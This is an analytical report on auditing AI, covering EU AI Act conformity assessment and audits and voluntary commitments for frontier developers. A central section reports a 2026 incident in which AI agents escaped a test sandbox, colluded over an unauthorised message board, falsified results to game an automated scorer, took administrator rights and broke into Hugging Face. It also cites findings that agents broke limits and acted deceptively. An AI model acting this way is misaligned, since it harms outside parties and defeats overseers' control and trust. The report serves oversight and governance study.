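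Whether a biometric system such as face recognition needs an outside assessor depends on harmonised standards, the technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows these standards is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. If the standards are late or do not adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can write "common specifications" to replace them. A developer that has fully applied either the standards or the specifications may assess itself or use a notified body. If neither exists, or the developer has applied only part of a standard, it must use a notified body.

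For products, the AI requirements become part of the existing assessment. Software that warns of sepsis, like Epic's, would probably count as a medical device in the EU and need assessment by a notified body for that reason. But the European Parliament and Council made clear that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself mean a notified body must assess it. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Those manufacturers keep that option if they also follow standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

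The amendment moved machinery from the group that includes medical devices to the group that includes cars and aircraft. The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the separate machinery law, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

### Three examples

Software that reroutes an electricity company's power when a line overheats is meant to prevent fires and injuries, so it is a safety component of critical infrastructure and therefore high-risk. Its developer still assesses it without an outside assessor. Software that only forecasts demand so that the company can buy electricity more cheaply is probably not high-risk, unless a wrong forecast could endanger people.

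A tool that ranks CVs is also high-risk, and it cannot use the exemption because it profiles applicants. Its developer must look for bias in the training data, take measures to correct it, and test the tool, but the developer also chooses the thresholds and judges the results. No outside auditor checks whether the developer has dealt with bias, and the public sees no impact ratios. New York City, by contrast, requires outside audits and published ratios but does not require anyone to act on them. In the EU, employers must tell applicants about the tool, and a rejected applicant can demand an explanation of its role in the decision.

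Police software that compares a suspect's face with custody photographs counts as remote biometric identification, so it may need an outside assessor. For systems meant for police, the assessor is the public authority that supervises them rather than a private notified body. The developer can avoid this assessment by fully applying the standards. In an emergency, police can start using a system before requesting authorisation.

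Even a thorough assessment of police software would cover only the product as its developer supplies it. In the British laboratory tests, differences between ethnic groups depended heavily on the threshold, which police can change. The Act partly deals with this by requiring police to follow the developer's instructions, so an assessor could check whether those instructions set a safe threshold.

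Under the same rules, providers would assess credit models like Upstart's and welfare models like Rotterdam's themselves, because these uses are on the Act's high-risk list but are not biometric.

### What a notified body examines

Annex VII sets out the outside assessment. The notified body first examines the developer's quality management system, which covers how the company designs, tests and monitors its AI. It then reads the technical documentation, which must include signed and dated test reports and describe the system's purpose, design choices, training data, and accuracy for the groups of people it is intended to be used on.

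Where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the data used to train and test the system. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It also has a legal right to inspect the trained model and its parameters (white-box access), but only if it makes a reasoned request after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. None of the auditors in New York had such a right, and Relman Colfax had to negotiate for what it saw of Upstart's model.

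If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for a listed use, or five for a product. The developer must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. If the developer of a system that keeps learning describes expected changes in advance, those changes do not require a new assessment.

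Developers choose their notified body, as platforms choose their auditors under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The AI Act has stronger protection against shopping for a lenient assessor. A developer must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, and a notified body that refuses a certificate must inform the others. Notified bodies may not offer consultancy that could compromise their independence, and most must carry liability insurance.

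### What reaches the public

Developers of most listed systems must enter them in an EU database before release. An entry gives the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available and the instructions for use. It also includes the declaration of conformity and any certificate from a notified body. The technical documentation, the test results and the notified body's reasoning stay confidential. A job applicant could therefore learn that a CV-screening tool exists and that its developer considers it compliant, but not how often it rejects women.

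A developer that has declared its system not high-risk must also register it. Since the amendment, the developer must state in its entry which exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons. An outsider who suspects the developer is wrong will have little information to check, though an authority can ask for the full assessment.

Public bodies, unlike private deployers, must register their own use of a listed system and may not use one that is missing from the database. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the database's section for policing and migration.

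The three examples end up with very different levels of disclosure:

| | Grid safety software | CV-ranking tool | Police face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | National register | EU database | Closed section of the EU database |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Not required | Required only if the employer is a public body or provides public services | Required |

The EU database covers listed uses, so medical software that is high-risk only because of product law will not appear in it.

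### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The assessment in the table's last row is the Act's main tool for examining how a system affects people in a particular place. Public bodies and private providers of public services must complete one before first using a listed system, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The same duty applies to lenders that score credit and insurers that price life or health cover.

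The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Deployers that are public bodies also add a summary to their entry in the database.

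The deployer writes this assessment itself, and nobody has to verify it. The student-grant agency DUO apparently overlooked indirect discrimination when it checked its own risk profile in 2019. Another agency could make the same mistake while filling in the EU questionnaire honestly, but the written assessment would at least give an outsider something to challenge.

### Documents and tests on request

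Article 77 gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, access to more than the database contains. They can obtain any documentation that the Act requires if they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough to determine whether a system has violated someone's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test with their close involvement.

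For a CV tool or a welfare model, this is the closest thing in the Act to an independent audit. An equality body that received complaints about a CV tool could read the developer's bias tests and, if they were inadequate, get the authority to run better ones. Confidentiality rules cover everything it learns. It also needs staff who can interpret the documents, and a reason to look at that particular tool. If New York's experience is a guide, it will receive few complaints.

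The 2026 amendment requires rights bodies to send these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. Rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly. The European Parliament and Council describe the change as a way to strengthen cooperation. It adds an intermediary, but it may help a small equality body that would struggle to get answers from a large foreign developer.

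Market surveillance authorities can also investigate without a request, and anyone can complain to them. If an authority finds that a system complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights, it can order the company to remove the risk.

### Why the rules are late

The amendment delayed the duties for listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the main reasons were that the standards were not ready and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for conformity assessment. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of member states' preparations, found that most countries were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming national authorities.

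Without standards, developers and assessors have to interpret very general language. The Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and the remaining risk to be "acceptable", but it sets no limit on, for instance, how much more often a face search may wrongly match Black women than white men.

Assessors are also scarce. A company normally seeks accreditation first, and a national authority then designates it as a notified body and informs the Commission. In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA announced in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026) that it was the first to be accredited for biometric AI under the Act, but accreditation alone does not make it a notified body. After the new dates were agreed, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027.

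Without standards, every developer of biometric AI must use a notified body, and there may be none available. For products, the amendment temporarily lets existing notified bodies assess compliance with the AI requirements if national authorities have already checked the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. Team-NB still doubts that less than two years is enough time to both designate the bodies and assess the devices.

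The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. A company that releases a CV tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

### The warning from PIP breast implants

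Notified bodies come from EU product law. Their best-known failure involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants before French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, approved PIP's quality system and the design documents for the implants. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice. It did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

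In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records. A notified body did have to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court said this work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law. German courts rejected Schmitt's claim, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a separate case in 2021.

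The AI Act improves on the rules that applied to PIP in one respect, by requiring a notified body to carry out its own tests if it is not satisfied with the developer's, but an assessor that has been deceived may well be satisfied and run none. After approval, the notified body must carry out periodic audits, but Annex VII does not require unannounced visits, and further tests of the system are optional. The EU's newer law on medical devices requires unannounced visits and sample tests, so AI in a medical device will face closer supervision than a face recognition system.

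Software is also easier to substitute than silicone. A dishonest developer could give the notified body one version of a model and sell another. The notified body could guard against this by testing a copy that a customer is using, but Annex VII does not require it to.

### Should outside assessment cover more systems?

The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to the other seven listed areas without a new act of Parliament, although Parliament or the Council can object. The Commission must consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

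One reason to require outside assessment of more systems is the developer's conflict of interest. A company that has spent years building a welfare model has a strong incentive to find that the model complies. Even an honest self-assessment can be wrong, as with Epic's tests of its first sepsis model. People who apply for benefits or asylum cannot choose another provider, and they rarely see enough to detect an error. The Commission must consider such dependence and imbalance of power when it decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list, but these factors do not determine who carries out the assessment. As a result, the Act can require an outside assessor for an AI system in a lift but not for one that helps to stop someone's income.

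Opponents can point to the shortage of assessors. If every hiring, credit and welfare system needed a certificate in 2027, developers would wait a long time, and small companies would struggle most with the cost. Assessors would also lack agreed criteria on discrimination. New York's audits show the risk of requiring audits without adequate rules on data. These are good reasons not to extend the procedure immediately, but they will weaken as standards appear and authorities designate more assessors.

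A more lasting objection is that a notified body examines the developer's product, while much of the harm occurs when a deployer uses it. A certificate for DUO's scoring system would not have revealed the disparity that arose when caseworkers chose whom to visit, and it might have reassured officials who should have kept investigating. For systems like DUO's, an outside check of the deployer's impact assessment and results could do more good than certifying the developer's product.

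The Commission could start by requiring only part of the Annex VII procedure. For example, notified bodies could examine the test data and error rates of hiring and welfare systems without reviewing the developer's whole quality system. Developers of listed systems first have to self-assess in December 2027, so the Commission will have little evidence on how well self-assessment works until some time after that.

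## Audits of frontier AI developers

The EU's notified bodies will assess AI systems built for particular uses, such as face recognition. Frontier developers train the general-purpose models that many such systems run on, and outsiders have so far examined these companies mostly by invitation. An investigation of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much an invited outsider can learn and how far the company controls the questions. Illinois will require yearly audits from January 2028, and six American companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

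### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They worked together for days to cheat on the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, to examine the agents' behavior. The two groups published their findings on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

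Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, at the end of July. It invited them back to clear up questions about the data, and then again to fill gaps they had pointed out in a draft.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
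3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added the seventh. Three other topics on METR's list were deferred: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI chose the period under review, June 26 to July 13.

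OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. However, they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request any further data.

The investigators also could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore had extensive documentary access but not even black-box access, so they could read what the model had done but could not run it again with different instructions to see what would change.

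METR does not accept payment for such assessments and took none here. It did accept about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models, which it used to analyse the data. Nobody profited from the credits, but without them the investigators could not have analysed so much data in the time they had.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI and the investigators negotiated wording to mark the cuts, and the report states on its first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

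Besides influencing redactions, OpenAI commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone as well as making corrections. METR acknowledged that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns affected some of its drafting decisions. Few auditors are this open about the pressure on them. METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

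Under a strict definition, this was an investigation rather than an audit, because the seven questions were about what had happened and included no standard by which the investigators could pass or fail OpenAI.

### What the investigators could and could not establish

| Subject | What they established | What remained uncertain or out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The internal model ran about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, about 5% | Whether other models played a small part |
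| Scale | About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack | A small share of the agents' messages and actions, which the data did not capture |
| Motive | Mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it | How training had produced this behaviour |
| Concealment | At least 96 transcripts contained falsified results, all of them small and obvious trials | Whether subtler falsification escaped notice |
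| The test | Many of its tasks were accidentally impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat | Whether agents had behaved similarly elsewhere |

The investigators tested whether the data from OpenAI was complete. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could easily have missed agents that helped in less obvious ways. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board.

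The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. If agents missing from the transcripts had written a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 would have had no match. The investigators concluded from this that the agents in the transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Paul Bouchaud's test of X's advertising archive used the same logic.

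This kind of check finds accidental gaps better than deliberate ones. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so a dishonest company could have removed an agent from both. The investigators saw no sign of this, but they also could not rule out that the agents had altered the records. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20.

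The more serious weakness was in the analysis. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in six days.

The investigators caught several mistakes by the analysis agents. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and a third described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A financial auditor would not let the client's bookkeeper summarise the ledgers, but here the only practical alternative was to leave most of the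 evidence unread.

The reported size of the message board is fairly reliable because it comes from counting files. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. That finding deserves less weight because it came from an automated search for deception, and the investigators worried that their analysis agents were too charitable.

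### How OpenAI's own report compares

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day. It covers a longer period, from May to late July, and addresses how the company responded, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine.

By this account, OpenAI had several warnings. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the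 break-in the next day, four days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.

OpenAI conceded that some early signs could have led to a faster response. It hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But METR and Redwood did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Although the June 27 alert falls within the dates they were investigating, they could not assess the decision to let the test continue, and what the public knows about that decision comes from OpenAI.

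OpenAI wrote in its account of the break-in that agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. The outsiders, METR and Redwood, found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer might catch them. The two explanations overlap, since some agents did look for solutions, but they call for different remedies, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped an agent that already had them.

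Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's 37-page report omitted the instructions it had given the agents and the example agent messages its staff had shown at a security conference earlier that month. The 91-page outside report quotes many of the agents' messages and describes in general terms the instructions, which told them to use one specified weakness in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail.

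### Was limited access better than none?

The sharpest criticism came from a commenter on the version of the report posted on the discussion site LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The commenter blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and control over its own report. If companies will not agree, the commenter argued, the law should require this for incidents above a set severity.

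A crash investigator can demand evidence and will ask about the airline's maintenance and training as well as what the aircraft did. The independent experts who investigated the OpenAI incident could ask what the agents did, but not whether the company's precautions were adequate. A reader who knows only that independent experts examined the incident may assume they also examined the precautions.

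There is also a good case for having accepted the terms. The alternative in July was to rely entirely on accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face. The investigators clarified the agents' motives, measured the scale of their cooperation, and published a detailed list of what they did not know. When they complained about incomplete data, OpenAI responded by sharing four times as many transcripts and allowing much faster analysis. METR considers early access especially valuable, and OpenAI's own understanding of the incident was still changing while the investigators were there.

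This voluntary arrangement works only if investigators can withdraw or say publicly what they were denied. It gives no protection when a company doesn't invite investigators. METR's argument that harsh terms might deter companies from volunteering is strongest for minor incidents that nobody would otherwise hear about. After a break-in at another company, the victim and the public are owed answers whether or not the developer wants to give them, which supports a legal duty for serious cases.

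### What Illinois will require

From January 2028, frontier developers covered by the Illinois law will need an independent audit every year. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with its own safety framework, the document that sets out which dangers the company tests for, which results would call for precautions, and what those precautions are.

Auditing a developer against its own framework avoids the need for agreed technical standards, whose absence has delayed the EU's rules for high-risk AI. Auditors can start with promises the developer has already made. The disadvantage is that the developer sets the standard it is judged by, as in the audits of online platforms, where EY judged Facebook against Facebook's own definition of a "timely" reply.

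Suppose Developer A promises in its framework to give outside testers 20 working days with each new model before release, while Developer B promises only "appropriate" outside testing. Both give their testers three days. An auditor has to report that A broke its promise but may find that B complied, even though testers had the same amount of time with each model. If A wants a clean report next year, rewriting its framework will be easier than delaying the release. Yearly audits could therefore lead developers to write vaguer frameworks unless the law also sets minimum content for them.

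A compliance audit can still address questions that an invited investigator cannot. If a developer's framework includes a rule for when staff must halt a test after a security alert, the auditor can check whether staff followed it. METR and Redwood could not ask a similar question about June 27. A yearly audit can also cover months when nothing has yet gone wrong.

Any law requiring audits of frontier AI developers has to deal with confidentiality, because a full report on a developer's security would be useful to thieves. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits. The developer would have published a redacted report, and the state's attorney general could have demanded the complete one, so a company could have kept a damaging finding from the public but not from the state. In the OpenAI investigation, by contrast, the fuller private report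 went to OpenAI.

### California and Virginia

California has since passed a lighter law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. The state now has to decide how to implement the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that those choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

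Two other California bills deal directly with outside checks. Under SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state would approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and a certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its models. This would give companies a reason to seek scrutiny without forcing it on them. The risk is that the protection would lead developers to look for the most lenient certifier and make it harder for someone injured by a badly tested model to win damages.

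Under AB 1405, as introduced the same year, auditors who carry out AI audits required by state law would have to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest. The bill would also create a public channel for reporting auditors' misconduct. New York City has no similar system for its hiring audits.

Virginia has so far opted for a study.

### Federal proposals

No federal law yet requires audits of frontier developers, but the companies have begun to ask for one. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. Its main requirements include evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports comparable across companies, third-party audits, and conditions on government purchasing.

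The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on that plan, objects that the plan lists duties that have to be carried out in sequence but omits the early steps. The objection applies well to audits, because somebody has to define a severe risk, choose a test for it and decide what result is acceptable before an auditor can judge whether a developer has controlled it. If a law requires the audit first, auditors will have to use the company's own definitions, tests and thresholds.

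*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a more demanding federal proposal, would start by defining a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. The national standards institute (NIST), government laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would together publish the scale within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants.

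The proposal's case for permanent examiners is that outside researchers typically arrive after something has gone wrong, as they did in the OpenAI investigation. An examiner on site in June could have asked about the first alert while there was still time to stop the test. The plan would be demanding for the agencies, though. Six months is a short time to agree on hazard levels for technology that changes this quickly, and an examiner who spends years inside one company may come to share its point of view.

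*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire specialists faster than a government agency. Its independence would depend on whether the companies it tests also control its budget and rules.

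### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. Anthropic had reported four such cases.

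The accord commits each company to four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quote its wording at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
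2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This structure resembles the one large companies use for financial reporting, with internal checks, internal audit, external audit and a board committee. The fourth layer is a strength because it lets the auditor report a problem to someone other than the managers responsible for it.

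The third layer's criterion is weak because a control can operate as intended and still be inadequate. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack. An auditor who checked only whether detection was operating as intended might have been satisfied, because the failure was in how people handled the alert. The accord also provides for reports to the board committee but not for publishing them, so customers may learn that an audit took place but not its result.

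The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later, but committed to carrying them out regardless. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but cautioned that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

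The original text had no dates, but the companies and the White House agreed on some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims for its board committee to have met.

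On this schedule, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor will apply. That could be useful if the auditor points out weak standards early, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging its own advice. The first real test of the accord will be whether any company reports a failed audit, but there is no deadline for auditors to finish or for companies to report a failure.

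### What developers promise on their own

Some developers had made narrower promises before the accord. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outsiders to test a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. An auditor in Illinois would struggle to find a breach of that promise, because OpenAI decides when it applies.

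In its Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in February 2026, Anthropic goes further in one respect by promising that, in certain circumstances, outside experts will review its risk reports with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. The review covers the company's reasoning as well as its test results. Here too, the developer wrote the conditions on which the promise depends. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and a voluntary policy covers only developers who are willing.

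Companies have also allowed examinations that no framework required. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR assessed each company as a whole, rather than individual models, to judge how likely these agents were to act against their developer's wishes. It found that on hard tasks agents often broke the limits set for them and acted deceptively. METR published this warning in May but had no power to make anyone act on it. The warning proved accurate two months later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to get credit for tasks that were often impossible.

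### What the EU asks of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers of models classed as capable of causing systemic risk. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to be in this class. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not require a yearly outside audit.

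A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, commits developers that sign it to having independent evaluators test their most capable models. Developers may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also reduces outside scrutiny most in the areas with the fewest experts.

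The Commission has stronger powers over these companies than any American body. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. Experts working for the Commission would not need the developer's consent, whereas METR and Redwood had to agree on their questions with OpenAI.

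### How much confidence an audit could give

The label "independent audit" could apply to an opinion based on six days on site or one based on a year of unrestricted access. To distinguish such audits, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. The levels describe how much a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusions, not how safe the developer is, much as accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance.

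At the first level, the auditor examines specific systems for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the developer. At the second, the auditor examines the whole organisation, sees more non-public material and accepts fewer of the developer's claims without checking them. The third and fourth levels are meant to remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor, and the fourth involves continuous verification. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The highest levels need methods that do not yet exist in practical form.

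The difference between the levels is easiest to see with a single piece of evidence, such as the OpenAI transcripts:

| Approach | How the auditor gets the transcripts | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the developer | The developer selects and supplies them | It may overlook or withhold important ones |
| Checks the developer | The auditor chooses the search and compares the results with other records | The developer may have altered both sets of records |
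| Assumes possible deception | Tamper-resistant systems log every run, and the auditor reads the logs directly | Someone may run a model on computers outside the system |

METR and Redwood began with the first approach and moved partway towards the second by tracing messages back to transcripts. They still relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had edited the transcripts, which would not be enough at the upper levels.

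A four-level scale could imply more precision than the field has, and companies could advertise a level as if it were a safety grade. But without some scale, the cheapest audit earns the same credit as the best one, and each company is free to choose the cheapest under the White House accord, which specifies only an "auditor or evaluator". The higher levels also depend on technical ways to let outsiders examine a model without exposing either side's secrets. In an early trial in August 2026, the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

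## What auditors can verify about transparency

METR and Redwood read more than a thousand transcripts from OpenAI's agents but could not run the main model. Auditors of hiring tools in New York may have only a list of applicants and their results. The eight cases differ just as much in their criteria and in what the public learned:

| Case | Access | Criteria | Verified | Not verified | What the public saw |
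|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools in New York | Lists of applicants with their group and result | None, because the law sets no pass mark | Selection rates and impact ratios | Results for applicants of unknown race or sex | A summary, if the employer posted one |
| Upstart's lending model | Applicant data, variables and a replica of the model | Fair-lending law, with thresholds the monitor chose | A lower approval rate for Black applicants | Whether combinations of variables stood in for race | Four reports that left out the approval rates |
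| Epic's sepsis model | Scores and patient records | Epic's published accuracy | The first version fell short; the second broadly matched | Whether alerts save lives | Journal articles with detailed results |
| Dutch fraud detection | From a bare description (SyRI) to the trained model (Rotterdam) | Human-rights law, an audit framework, the four-fifths rule | Missing controls, and DUO's disparity at each step | How SyRI scored people, and why DUO's caseworkers chose as they did | A judgment and full reports |
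| Police facial recognition in Britain | The software, run on volunteers' photographs | No statistically significant difference between groups | Error rates by group at each threshold | How officers handle possible matches | The database test, about 15 months after police chiefs learned of the bias |
| Large online platforms | Documents, interviews and some code | Duties in the Digital Services Act, often as the platform defined them | Response times and published ranking factors | Whether precautions reduce harm | Yearly audit reports |
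| High-risk AI under the EU AI Act | Documents and data, with the model as a last resort | The Act's requirements | Nothing yet, as the duties begin in December 2027 | How deployers will use the system | For most listed uses, a database entry without test results |
| OpenAI's agents | About 1,300 transcripts and talks with nine researchers | None, only seven questions | The scale of the attack and its main motive | Whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate | A redacted report |

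Greater access did not always allow auditors to establish more. The Michigan researchers gave a clear answer about Epic's sepsis model without seeing its formula. The journalists in Rotterdam had the whole model but still could not tell how many people the city had wrongly investigated.

### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a January 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and 20 co-authors, argues that auditors need to see inside a model and know how its developer built it. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so black-box tests can reveal faults but cannot rule them out. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which change to an input is most likely to cause a failure, and can train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

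One example is a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only compare the answers it gives to users who say they are conservative with those it gives to users who say they are liberal. An auditor with white-box access can also check whether the model's internal state represents the user's politics. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence against flattery than similar answers to both groups.

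Companies object that such access exposes trade secrets and could let someone steal the model. Casper's team replied that auditors can run their tests on the developer's servers without copying the parameters, or work in a secure room at its offices. They pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites.

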